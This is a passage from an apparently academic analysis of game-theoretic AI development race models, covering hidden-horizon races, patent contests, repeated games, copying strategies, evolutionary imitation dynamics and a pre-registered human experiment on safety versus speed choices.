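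The early innovation zone, where Han and colleagues warn against regulating for safety, exists because time is valuable in their model. That assumption is reasonable if a company can start another profitable project as soon as the first one ends, or if customers benefit from having the technology earlier. But with a hidden horizon, speed determines only who gets the prize.

The policy advice also reverses in the late regime. Han and colleagues find a zone there in which imitation leads companies to play too safe, and they conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that zone. Without detection, this happens because a Conditionally Safe company earns almost 2 per round against an Always Unsafe one and, as the loser, faces no setback. Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant when 1 + 2 > (1 − p)(2 + 2), which means p > 0.25, but two Unsafe companies would earn more than two Safe ones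 until p reaches 0.50.

If the trailing company bore the same risk as the winner, the condition would be 1 + 2(1 − p) > 4(1 − p), which again gives p = 0.50, and the zone would vanish. Han and colleagues get this result in a variant where a setback hits both companies. The case for encouraging risk in a long race depends partly on the assumption that setbacks don't affect the loser.

Detection can produce excessive caution in another way. If an Unsafe company has a 50 per cent chance of being found out each round, a Safe rival often gets the whole market and earns 1.8 per round on average, while the Unsafe company earns 1.2. Imitation then favours Always Safe even when the risk is zero, although two Unsafe companies would earn 1.5 each and two Safe ones only 1.

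These zones also come from a model in which every company is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulated the finish-line race on networks, where companies compete only with their neighbours. On a regular grid, the borders of the zones hardly moved. On networks where a few companies have very many connections and most have few, unsafe play became rarer at almost every combination of risk and speed. A regulator who relied on the original borders might therefore intervene more than necessary in an industry with this kind of network.

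### Patent races and contests

Economists modelled races for a single prize long before anyone applied such models to AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace the work back to models from 1979 and 1980 by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in which firms decide once how much to invest in research. Later models let firms watch each other's progress and respond. Economists used them to study how a firm can pre-empt its rivals, when a laggard can leap ahead, and why a firm that has fallen too far behind becomes discouraged.

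In a patent race, moving fast usually costs money, so a discouraged laggard saves money by slowing down. In the AI development race, safety is what costs money and losers face no setback, so a discouraged company has no reason to slow down.

The sharp jump at a tie is an extreme case of what economists call a contest, a rule that turns each competitor's performance into a chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a rule in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, the prize is a lottery that ignores speed, and as the factor grows, the contest approaches winner-take-all. In the paper's baseline, a lab with a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

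Three labs in this model decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them. Gan varied how decisive an early arrival is:

| Contest | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed has no effect on who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half as decisive as baseline | 8% | 49% |
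| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| Twice as decisive | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

The probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and chose the baseline contest so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. But the direction of the effect agrees with the calculations for a shared prize, in which a company also races less when a lead wins it less of the prize.

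In Gan's model, an early finish also benefits everyone, since labs prefer to collect the prize sooner, but this effect is small. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. The preference for an earlier prize accounts for 0.0025 of that, and competition over who gets it accounts for 0.075. The remaining 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan acknowledges that competition's share is large partly because the fitting procedure assigns to it whatever the other two factors can't explain.

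Firms can race even without a jump in payoff or a single prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises smoothly with its capability and falls smoothly with its rival's. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and at intermediate risk there is also an equilibrium in which the firms hold back. Part of the reason is that both firms' profits grow when they advance together, so some racing benefits both, as it does in the finish-line race.

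Laboratory evidence supports the idea that an all-or-nothing prize makes people compete harder. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared three rules: a prize for the best performer, a lottery in which better performance raises the chance of winning, and a prize divided in proportion to performance. Effort was highest when the best performer won, as theory predicted. The working-paper version (Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, 2012) also reported that participants put more effort into the lottery than into the divided prize, although the two have the same equilibrium. Payoffs in the lottery were lower and more unequal. An indivisible prize seems to draw more effort than its expected value justifies. Effort in these contests endangered nobody, so the results don't show how much danger people accept.

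The same three economists also found a possible drawback of sharing the prize. In *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (2010), they let people choose whether to compete, and the proportional prize drew more entrants and produced more total achievement because it discouraged weaker competitors less. The model of the AI development race fixes the number of companies in advance, so the benefit of sharing calculated above leaves out any new companies that a shared prize would attract.

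## What the hidden horizon does, and what it cannot do

Suppose that the race lasts exactly nine rounds and that both companies know it. Both have played Safe for eight rounds, so each has 8 units and they are level. The maximum risk p is 0.9. In the ninth round, a company can expect these totals:

| Its choice in round nine | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 8.6 |
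| Unsafe | 99.4 | 54 |

A company that alone plays Unsafe in the last round collects 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 if it avoids a setback. One Unsafe round in nine gives it a setback risk of 0.9/9 = 0.1, so it expects 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4. If both play Unsafe, each expects 0.9 × (8 + 2 + 50) = 54. Unsafe is the better choice for each company whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they both played Safe, which would give them 59 each. The last round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though a choice between Always Safe and Always Unsafe at the same risk is a Stag Hunt.

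A company that knows what will happen in round nine can reason backward to decide what to do in round eight, which game theorists call *backward induction*. If both companies have played Safe for seven rounds, both will still play Unsafe in round nine whatever they do in round eight, so playing Safe now can't persuade a rival to play Safe later. This makes round eight a prisoner's dilemma too. Counting both remaining rounds, a company whose rival plays Safe in round eight expects 89.1 from Unsafe and 54 from Safe. If its rival plays Unsafe, it expects 48.8 from Unsafe and 9.6 from Safe.

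In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, two players who reason backward from the last round never cooperate. In the AI race, this reasoning can fail before it reaches the first round, because the setback risk builds up with each Unsafe round. At p = 0.9, as shown earlier, opening with Safe and finishing behind an Always Unsafe rival is worth 16.6 units, against 6.8 for racing level with it. A known end therefore allows some Safe play at this level of risk, but it rules out a race that is Safe throughout, because at least one company would gain by changing its last move.

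### How a random end can sustain cooperation

Backward induction needs a last round to start from, and under the hidden horizon there isn't one. From round five onward, each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and on average four more follow, however long the race has already run. A company can therefore never conclude that its rival has no chance left to reply.

A hidden end is enough to make cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cooperating players get 3 each per round and two defecting players get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players follow a strategy called *grim trigger*, which means they cooperate until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.8, it lasts five rounds on average. A player who cooperates throughout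 expects 5 × 3 = 15. A player who defects in the first round expects 5 from that round and 1 from each of an average of four further rounds, for a total of 9. Cooperation is therefore the better choice, because defecting triggers retaliation.

In general, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the probability of another round is at least g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the example, g is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so the game must continue with probability at least one half. Cooperation is then only one possible equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

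### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters usually create such games by random termination (Frechette and Yuksel, 2016). After each round, the game continues with a probability that the players know. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The papers used prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and chances of another round, and most had participants play many games in a row against changing partners.

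The share of participants who cooperated in the first round of a game depended heavily on experience:

| | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of another round 0.105 (estimate) | 49% | 20% |
| Probability of another round 0.895 (estimate) | 62% | 81% |
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 53% |

The upper two rows are estimates for a single set of payoffs, and the lower two are averages over the experiments. Beginners hardly responded to the chance of another round, while experienced players responded strongly. The decline where cooperation can't be an equilibrium matches an earlier result from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Participants in the AI race experiment each played only one race, so these results give little reason to expect that they responded strongly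 to the hidden horizon, whatever the theory implies.

Even with experience, only about half the participants cooperated when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and the rate varied widely between experiments. Part of the explanation is the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. The grim trigger formula omits this loss because it assumes the other player will cooperate at the start. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player who seriously doubted that the other would cooperate.

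Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* tested whether people respond to the uncertain end itself or only to the length of the game. It compared randomly ending games with games that had a known number of rounds and the same expected length, and people cooperated more when the end was random. But the survey reports mixed results from other games. In a trust game, experienced players trusted each other more when the end was random, while in a public goods game total contributions were no higher. A steep fall in cooperation just before a known end is a much more consistent finding.

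An experiment by Reuben and Suetens, also covered in the survey, tested the motive more directly. Players could submit one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. They cooperated more often when it wasn't the last. Much of their cooperation was therefore meant to influence the other player's future behaviour, as the theory assumes.

Participants seem to understand a random end. When Dal Bó asked them how long they expected games to last, their average guesses were 1.96 rounds where the correct answer was 2, and 3.81 where it was 4. Selten and colleagues objected that no experiment can go on forever, so people may expect an end that the rules don't mention. But the survey found no sign that cooperation collapsed toward the end of sessions with random termination.

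### A lead that retaliation cannot undo

The theory relies on two features of the prisoner's dilemma that the AI race lacks. The first is that mutual defection gives each player a lower payoff than mutual cooperation, so retaliation leaves a defector worse off than if both had kept cooperating. A round of the AI race is a Deadlock, in which each player gets a higher round payoff when both are Unsafe than when both are Safe. A rival that retaliates by switching to Unsafe for good could therefore deter the first offender only through the prize or the setback.

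The second feature is that nothing carries over from one round to the next except the players' memories, whereas in the race progress carries over too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), which models technology races between states, criticises the standard repeated games used to study arms races for having no stocks of arms or knowledge that persist and change over time.

Suppose two companies follow strategies under which both play Safe for as long as the race lasts. Each strategy may include any form of retaliation if the other company stops playing Safe. Now suppose one company instead plays Safe for four rounds and Unsafe in every round after that.

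The rival sees nothing unusual during the first four rounds. Because both companies choose at the same moment, it plays Safe again in round five. The first company then has 5.5 steps and the rival has 5. After that, the first company moves 1.5 steps per round, the fastest possible pace. The rival can keep the gap at half a step by playing Unsafe or let it grow by playing Safe, but it can't catch up, so the first company wins whenever the race ends.

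The rival can still influence only the first company's round payoff, which is 2.4 if the rival plays Safe and 2 if it plays Unsafe. It cannot change the first company's progress or setback risk. The harshest possible retaliation therefore lowers the first company's payoff by 0.4 units per round, or 1.6 units over the four further rounds expected after round five.

This lets us calculate an expected payoff that the company can count on whatever the rival does. Let T be the number of rounds in the race.

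- The company earns 4 units in the first four rounds, 2.4 in round five and at least 2 in each of the remaining T − 5 rounds. With the prize, it has at least 96.4 + 2T.
- It has played Unsafe in T − 4 of T rounds, so it keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p(T − 4)/T, which equals 1 − p + 4p/T.
- Multiplying the two gives (96.4 + 2T)(1 − p) + 8p + 385.6p/T.
- The average of T is 9. The average of 1/T is 0.132, which is more than 1/9 because short races are common and weigh heavily in this average.

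Putting in the averages gives 114.4(1 − p) + 8p + 50.9p, or

114.4 − 55.5p.

A company that switches gets 64.5 at p = 0.9 and 81.1 at p = 0.6, compared with 59 for one that stays Safe. Switching remains better until p is almost 1, but at p = 1 it brings 58.9, slightly less than staying Safe.

A longer Safe record closes this last gap because it dilutes the risk. The next table shows a company's expected total when it decides, after both companies have played Safe in every round so far. It assumes the rival replies with Unsafe from the next round on.

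| Round of the switch | Chance that the race gets that far | Stay Safe | Switch, p = 0.9 | Switch, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 59 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| 6 | 80% | 60 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 33% | 64 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| 20 | 3.5% | 74 | 106.7 | 104.2 |

A company can therefore plan to play Safe for five rounds and then switch to Unsafe if the race continues. It loses nothing by this plan if the race stops at five rounds, and it gains if the race goes on, whatever the level of risk, even if playing Unsafe in every round would make a setback certain. Safe play by both companies throughout the race is therefore not the outcome of any Nash equilibrium when companies may use any strategy, because in an equilibrium no player has a better plan. This holds even if the rival makes threats it would be unwilling to carry out, because no threat can reduce the payoff below the one calculated.

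Fernández Domingos and Han looked for equilibria only among Always Safe, Always Unsafe and the two strategies that copy the rival. None of these allows a player to switch unprovoked after several rounds, so mutual Safe play can still be an equilibrium outcome in their model at p = 0.9. Pham and colleagues used the same four strategies as their benchmark for language models. Neither 2026 paper solves the game with unrestricted strategies.

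The argument above doesn't solve the game either. It rules out one outcome but doesn't determine how often companies would play Unsafe in equilibrium or when they would start.

### Which assumptions the argument needs

The calculation treats a company as indifferent to risk. At p = 0.9, a company that switches in round five has a 42 per cent chance of ending with nothing, and many people would refuse that risk for an average gain of 5.5 units. By round twenty, the chance of ending with nothing has fallen to 17 per cent and the average gain has grown to almost 33 units. A company that values money by its square root, a common textbook model of risk aversion, would refuse the switch in round five but accept it in round twenty. The conclusion therefore holds under moderate risk aversion, though the temptation may arise only in the few races that last long enough. It would not hold if a company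 refused any chance of losing everything. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between attitudes to risk and cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but those games rarely involve losing all earnings at once.

The results depend more on the rule that risk is a share of rounds. If each Unsafe round carried a fixed 22.6 per cent chance of disaster, a single Unsafe round at the end of the race would still be worthwhile, as shown earlier. Under the hidden horizon, though, a company that takes the lead must keep playing Unsafe to hold it against a rival that retaliates, and each of those rounds carries another chance of disaster. Switching to Unsafe in round five would give the company an expected total of about 45, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

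Retaliation can work if a record of Safe rounds doesn't dilute the risk. The leader stays ahead, but can't return to Safe without giving up the lead. Switching to Unsafe in round five is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster per Unsafe round is below about 15 per cent, and waiting for a longer Safe record doesn't help. Because the horizon is hidden, a threat to race for the rest of the game can deter the first Unsafe move, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

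The proof also needs Unsafe to be the fastest action available. If a rival could make up the half step in round six by some extraordinary effort and then match the first company's speed, switching in round five at p = 0.9 would win the whole prize only if the race stopped at once. The expected total would drop to about 44, well below 59. After nineteen Safe rounds, however, switching would roughly break even, because the long record would keep the setback risk low. A way to catch up therefore restores much of retaliation's deterrent effect, but not all of it in a long race.

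This point is central to Stafford and Trager's model. A state that leads the race can share some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return stops pursuing a dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement. Regular payments of money don't have this effect. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. In the hidden-horizon game, players cannot share progress, and a rival cannot close even a half-step lead.

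Finally, the setback is the only penalty in the game. A regulator's fine or the loss of customers could deter the switch where the rival can't. Without counting the setback, a company gains at most half the prize plus 5.4 units by switching, so a guaranteed penalty of 56 units would always outweigh the gain. The penalty would have to apply whether the company won or lost, and even if somebody discovered the Unsafe round after the race ended.

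### Fixed ends and ends that the companies bring about

The hidden horizon is unusual because the companies can neither foresee the end of the race nor influence it. Many models of arms and technology races are static and have a known endpoint. Stafford and Trager place *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model of AI development by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in this group. A static model can show how much safety the competitors give up, but not whether the threat of a renewed race could hold them to an agreement, since nobody acts again after seeing what the others did.

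In other models, the length of the race depends on what the competitors do. Stafford and Trager argue that real arms competition works this way. In their model, research also advances partly by chance, so nobody knows when a state will reach the decisive milestone. Han and colleagues' finish-line race is simpler, because the companies can see the end approaching. Their usual race is 100 steps long, with a prize of 10,000. If both companies play Safe for 97 rounds and one then plays Unsafe twice, that company reaches 98.5 steps and then 100. The rival, which plays Safe in the first of these two rounds, has then completed only 98. Even if it responds with Unsafe in the next round, it reaches only 99.5 and loses. The winner's setback risk is p × 2/99, or about 2 per cent at most, and it gets the whole prize instead of half.

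With a hidden horizon, a company that wants to overtake a Safe rival has to weigh the benefit of a longer Safe record against the chance that the race ends in a tie before it switches to Unsafe. From round five on, that chance is 20 per cent for each round it waits. If the company's switch is permanent and the rival responds by playing Unsafe for the rest of the race, the best time to switch at a risk of p = 0.6 is round five, the last round that is certain to take place. At p = 0.9, the best time is round seven, which gives an expected total of 67.7 at the start of the race.

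## Strategies that copy the rival, and which of them survive

A company that plans its switch to Unsafe in advance has to count rounds. It could instead copy its rival's previous action. Conditionally Safe (CS) and Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) companies both do this after the first round, but CS opens with Safe and CAS with Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han solved the game for companies that can choose only among CS, CAS, Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU).

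CS is the race's version of tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues had already included it in the finish-line race because a careful company might cut corners once it saw a rival gaining speed. Fernández Domingos and Han included CAS, a newer strategy, because many of their participants opened with Unsafe and later responded to the rival. They therefore chose the four strategies partly to fit the behaviour the model was meant to explain.

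### The first move and the last

A company that copies its rival chooses its own first move, then repeats all of the rival's moves except the last. Its lead over the rival is therefore the progress from its own first move minus the progress from the rival's last move.

A CS company opens with a move worth 1 step. It is then level with its rival if the rival's last move was Safe and half a step behind if that move was Unsafe, so it can never finish ahead. A CAS company opens with 1.5 steps, which puts it half a step ahead if the rival's last move was Safe and level if that move was Unsafe, so it can never finish behind.

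The same subtraction works after every round. A CS company plays Unsafe exactly when it is behind and Safe when it is level, while a CAS company plays Safe when it is ahead and Unsafe when it is level. Fernández Domingos and Han present the two strategies as approximations to a richer rule, in which a player's readiness to choose Unsafe depends on its distance from the rival. A copier always stays within half a step of the rival, and in that range copying matches the richer rule.

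In most repeated games, being one move behind hardly matters. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) proves that a rival's advantage over tit-for-tat is bounded if and only if the game is an exact potential game, meaning that a single function of the players' actions records what any player gains by changing its own. A round of the race qualifies because switching from Safe to Unsafe gains a company 1.4 units whatever the rival does. Counting only round payoffs, a rival can get at most 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8 units ahead of a CS company, however long the race lasts. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) adds that in an infinitely repeated potential game, tit-for-tat equalises the two players' expected payoffs.

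The prize destroys this protection. A rival whose last move is Unsafe finishes half a step ahead of CS and takes all 100 units.

### Sixteen pairings

Most of the pairings are simple. When AS and CS companies meet in any combination, everyone plays Safe throughout and expects 59. When AU and CAS companies meet in any combination, everyone plays Unsafe throughout and expects 68(1 − p). The totals for AS against AU are also familiar. That leaves three pairings, shown here for six rounds, with S for Safe and U for Unsafe:

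| Pairing | First company | Second company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS against AU | S U U U U U | U U U U U U | CS always half a step behind |
| CAS against AS | U S S S S S | S S S S S S | CAS always half a step ahead |
| CAS against CS | U S U S U S | S U S U S U | CAS ahead after odd rounds, level after even ones |

In the last pairing, each company copies the other's previous move, so they take turns choosing Unsafe for the rest of the race. Whether CAS wins or ties depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. The probability of an odd number is 0.2/(1 − 0.64) = 5/9, where 0.2 is the chance that the race ends after any given round and 0.64 is the chance that it continues for two more.

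Fernández Domingos and Han estimated the totals for each pairing that includes CS or CAS by simulating 10,000 races. The totals can be calculated exactly from a few averages.

- **CS against AU.** CS earns the 16.6 already calculated for a company that plays Safe only in round one, and as the loser it keeps all of it. AU earns 2.4 + 16 + 100 = 118.4 and keeps it with probability 1 − p.
- **CAS against AS.** CAS earns 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4, with one Unsafe round in a race of T rounds. The setback risk is p/T. With 0.132 as the average of 1/T, the setback costs it 14.4p on average. AS earns 0.6 + 8 = 8.6.
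- **CAS against CS.** Odd races last 8.56 rounds on average and even ones 9.56. Each company earns about 1.5 per round, and in an odd race CAS gets 0.9 more than this in total and CS 0.9 less. Before any setback, CAS expects 5/9 × 113.7 + 4/9 × 64.3 = 91.8, and CS expects 5/9 × 11.9 + 4/9 × 64.3 = 35.2. CS is at risk only in a tie, where half its rounds were Unsafe, which costs it 14.3p. CAS is at risk in every race, which costs it 50.2p.

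The full table gives the expected total of the company in the row against the rival in the column:

| | AS | AU | CS | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 59 | 5.4 | 59 | 8.6 |
| **AU** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) | 118.4(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |
| **CS** | 59 | 16.6 | 59 | 35.2 − 14.3p |
| **CAS** | 110.4 − 14.4p | 68(1 − p) | 91.8 − 50.2p | 68(1 − p) |

Conditional safety (CS) does at least as well as unconditional safety (AS) in every column, and does better against the two strategies that open with Unsafe.

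### Which pairs are equilibria

To find the equilibria, one looks for each rival's best reply, the strategy that earns most against it. At the three risk levels in the experiment, the best replies and their expected totals are:

| Rival | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | AU, 109.4 | CAS, 101.8 | CAS, 97.4 |
| AU | AU or CAS, 61.2 | AU or CAS, 27.2 | CS, 16.6 |
| CS | AU, 106.6 | CAS, 61.6 | CS or AS, 59 |
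| CAS | AU or CAS, 61.2 | AU or CAS, 27.2 | CS, 22.4 |

Two strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the only equilibria are the pairings of AU and CAS, including each against itself. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium is CS against CS. AS is never part of an equilibrium, because the best reply to it is always to open with Unsafe, whatever the level of risk. Even at p = 1, a company playing CAS against an AS rival expects a payoff of 96, compared with 59 if it stays Safe. These results agree with the published ones.

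Fernández Domingos and Han also argue, more generally, that because AU and CAS companies behave identically when they meet, if any pairing of the two is an equilibrium, every pairing must be. This holds at the risks they tested but not at every risk. An equilibrium also requires that no third strategy do better, and CS does much better against CAS than against AU. CS always loses to AU, which never slows down. CAS responds to CS's Safe opening by playing Safe, which lets CS draw level and tie in four races out of nine.

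CS therefore becomes the better reply to CAS once 35.2 − 14.3p exceeds 68(1 − p), at p = 0.61, and the better reply to AU only once 16.6 exceeds 68(1 − p), at p = 0.76. Between these values of p, two AU companies are in equilibrium, but two CAS companies are not, nor is a mixed pair. A CS company facing another CS company gains by switching to CAS until 91.8 − 50.2p falls to 59, at p = 0.65.

| Maximum risk p | Equilibria among the four strategies |
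|---|---|
| Below 0.61 | AU and CAS, in any combination |
| 0.61 to 0.65 | Both AU, or one CS and one CAS |
| 0.65 to 0.76 | Both AU, or both CS |
| Above 0.76 | Both CS |

In the narrow second band, companies can settle into unequal roles. At p = 0.63, the company that opens with Unsafe has an expected payoff of 60.1 and the one that opens with Safe has 26.2, yet neither would gain by changing its strategy alone.

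When AS and AU were the only strategies, mutual Safe play was an equilibrium from p = 0.515 upward, and mutual Unsafe play was one up to p = 0.921. The copying strategies narrow this overlap from both ends. CAS can overtake a Safe rival at a fraction of the risk of AU, which makes mutual safety harder to sustain. Mutual racing also becomes harder to sustain, because CS gives a company a tolerable way to lose. The 0.6 condition had a Safe equilibrium in the smaller game and loses it only because of CAS. If companies could play only AS, AU or CS, racing all the way would still not be worthwhile at that risk.

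We can partly check how much these results depend on the choice of strategies. A rule based only on the rival's last action consists of an opening move and a reply to each of two actions, so there are eight such rules, and the model includes four of them. At p = 0.9, a player in mutual CS gains nothing by switching to any of the other four. The best of them against a CS rival opens with Unsafe and then always plays Safe, which yields a tie and an expected payoff of 53, less than the 59 from CS. As the previous section showed, a player can gain by switching to a rule that counts rounds, because such a rule can turn to Unsafe unprovoked after a long run of Safe play.

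### Losing on purpose

The equilibrium at p = 0.9 is unique because a company facing an AU rival gets 16.6 units if it loses the race, but expects only 6.8 if it keeps pace. The winner expects 11.8, so at this level of risk the loser does better than the winner.

A company that knew its rival was AU could get the same 16.6 by playing Safe in any one of the first five rounds and Unsafe in all the others. This would secure its own earnings, but its development would be almost as reckless as its rival's.

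Deliberate trailing, which removes the Unsafe equilibrium at high risk, depends on the rule that exempts losers from the setback. If the loser faced the same draw as the winner, the payoff from trailing would fall from 16.6 to about 3.3 at p = 0.9, as shown earlier, below the 6.8 from racing. Racing would again be the best reply to racing, and two AU companies would stay in equilibrium up to p = 0.921, the same limit as in the game without copying. Mutual CS would also remain an equilibrium. Nobody loses when two CS companies meet, and a company that switches to CAS never finishes behind, so the exemption doesn't affect whether switching raises its payoff.

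The size of the prize matters too. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, two AU companies would each expect 518(1 − p), and trailing, which yields 16.6 units, would be better only when p is above 0.97. In the finish-line race, Han and colleagues usually assume a prize so large that the loser's round payoffs are negligible. In that setting, adding CS to AS and AU doesn't change the conditions under which companies come to play Safe.

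### Imitation in a population

An equilibrium describes companies that have already found their best replies. It doesn't explain how they would find them, or which equilibrium they would reach when there are several. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also used an evolutionary model, in which companies copy each other's whole strategies between races. It works as follows:

1. Each of Z = 100 companies has one of the four strategies. Every company is equally likely to meet every other, so its success is its average expected total against the rest, taken from a payoff table like the one above.
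2. One company compares itself with another. If its own strategy earns f<sub>B</sub> and the other's earns f<sub>A</sub>, it adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>))).
3. With a small probability μ, called the mutation rate, a company tries out a strategy at random instead.
4. The process repeats indefinitely.

The number β sets how strongly companies respond to differences in earnings. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from statistical mechanics because it covers everything from random drift to almost always copying the more successful strategy. If β is zero, a company adopts the other strategy with probability 0.5, whatever the two earn. At β = 2, the main setting in the race model, it adopts a strategy that earns one unit more with probability 0.88, and one that earns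 three units more with probability 0.998. It can also copy a worse strategy by mistake.

Because of mutation, the population never settles permanently. It moves among the 176,851 possible compositions of 100 companies and four strategies. Its *stationary distribution* is the share of time it spends in each composition over the long run. The model's predicted rate of Unsafe play is the average of the rates in each composition, weighted by those shares.

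At β = 2, Fernández Domingos and Han found that AU is the most common strategy up to a maximum risk of about 0.2, CAS from there to about 0.6, and CS above that. Pham and colleagues reconstructed the model as a benchmark for language models and reported these rates:

| Maximum risk p | Most common strategy | Predicted Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AU | 99.2% |
| 0.6 | CAS | 98.0% |
| 0.9 | CS | 1.9% |

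The first change, from AU to CAS, barely affects what companies do. Two CAS companies both open with Unsafe and then copy each other, so they never play Safe. CAS differs from AU only against a rival that plays Safe, and a population of CAS companies has hardly any such rivals.

The occasional AS and CS newcomers also explain why the change comes near 0.2. AU and CAS earn the same against each other, so only these newcomers can make their earnings differ. Against one newcomer of each kind, the combined expected earnings are 240(1 − p) for AU and 202.2 − 64.6p for CAS, which are equal at p = 0.22. Below that, the extra earnings from constant Unsafe play outweigh the risk. Above it, CAS does better because it eases off when the rival is Safe.

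The second change is the important one. The population abandons Unsafe play near p = 0.6, even though two AU companies remain in equilibrium up to p = 0.76. This happens through drift. In a population of AU companies, a CAS newcomer earns exactly as much as everyone else, so CAS can spread by chance. In Han and colleagues' version of the model, each newcomer takes over or dies out before the next one arrives, and a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/Z, here one in a hundred. Once most companies are CAS, a CS newcomer can invade at any risk above 0.61. The claim that AU and CAS pairings are equilibria under the same conditions is therefore false, and this matters because CAS gives the population a way out of an Unsafe equilibrium that CS could not invade directly.

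Drift can undermine safety in the same way. In a population of CS companies, AS earns as much as CS, since everyone plays Safe. If AS spread to about a quarter of the population at p = 0.9, CAS would start to earn more than either by overtaking the AS companies. Selection works against this as long as a few Unsafe companies remain, because a CS company expects 22.4 against a CAS rival, while an AS company expects 8.6. Fernández Domingos and Han found that AS almost never becomes established at any of the three risk levels, and the low rate of Unsafe play at p = 0.9 suggests that this kind of collapse is rare.

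The predicted drop from 98.0 to 1.9 per cent is less firm than it looks, because the 0.6 condition is very close to the point where the drop occurs. In a population of CAS companies at that risk, a CAS company has an expected payoff of 27.2 and a CS newcomer has 26.6, a difference worth about one penny in the experiment.

A modest dislike of risk would reverse this result. If companies valued money by its square root, the textbook assumption used earlier, CS would be the best reply to AU, CAS and itself at p = 0.6. CS would then be the only equilibrium in the 0.6 condition, as it is in the 0.9 condition, so the model would no longer give a reason to expect much more Unsafe play in one condition than in the other.

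The sharpness of the jump also depends on how reliably companies copy success. Fernández Domingos and Han fit human play best with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05. At that β, a company that sees another earning 50 units more adopts its strategy with a probability of only 0.62, and all four strategies survive in more equal proportions.

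## How people play the race

With strong selection, the evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98.0 to 1.9 per cent of rounds when the maximum risk p rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, however, people played Unsafe in 55.8 per cent of rounds at the lower risk and 56.4 per cent at the higher one.

### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, a month before the first session. They predicted that people would play Safe more often at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.6, and that a person's general attitude to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe. Registration commits researchers to a prediction and a test before they see the data, so they can't later pick whichever comparison supports their hypothesis.

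The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for research. Each participant first chose one of six gambles on a coin flip. The safest paid 28 units whichever side came up, the riskiest paid either 2 or 70, and the others lay in between. The software then paired participants at random for a single race, in which each represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". Those who finished received £2 plus their earnings from the gamble and the race.

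More than a quarter of the recruits did not complete the experiment, mostly because they ran out of time or failed the comprehension test five times. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. It starts at round two because players in round one have no earlier choice to respond to.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 147 | 128 | 196 | 471 |
| In the main analysis | 97 | 105 | 136 | 338 |
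| Share from South Africa | 69% | 23% | 43% | 44% |
| Average Unsafe play | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 58.4% |

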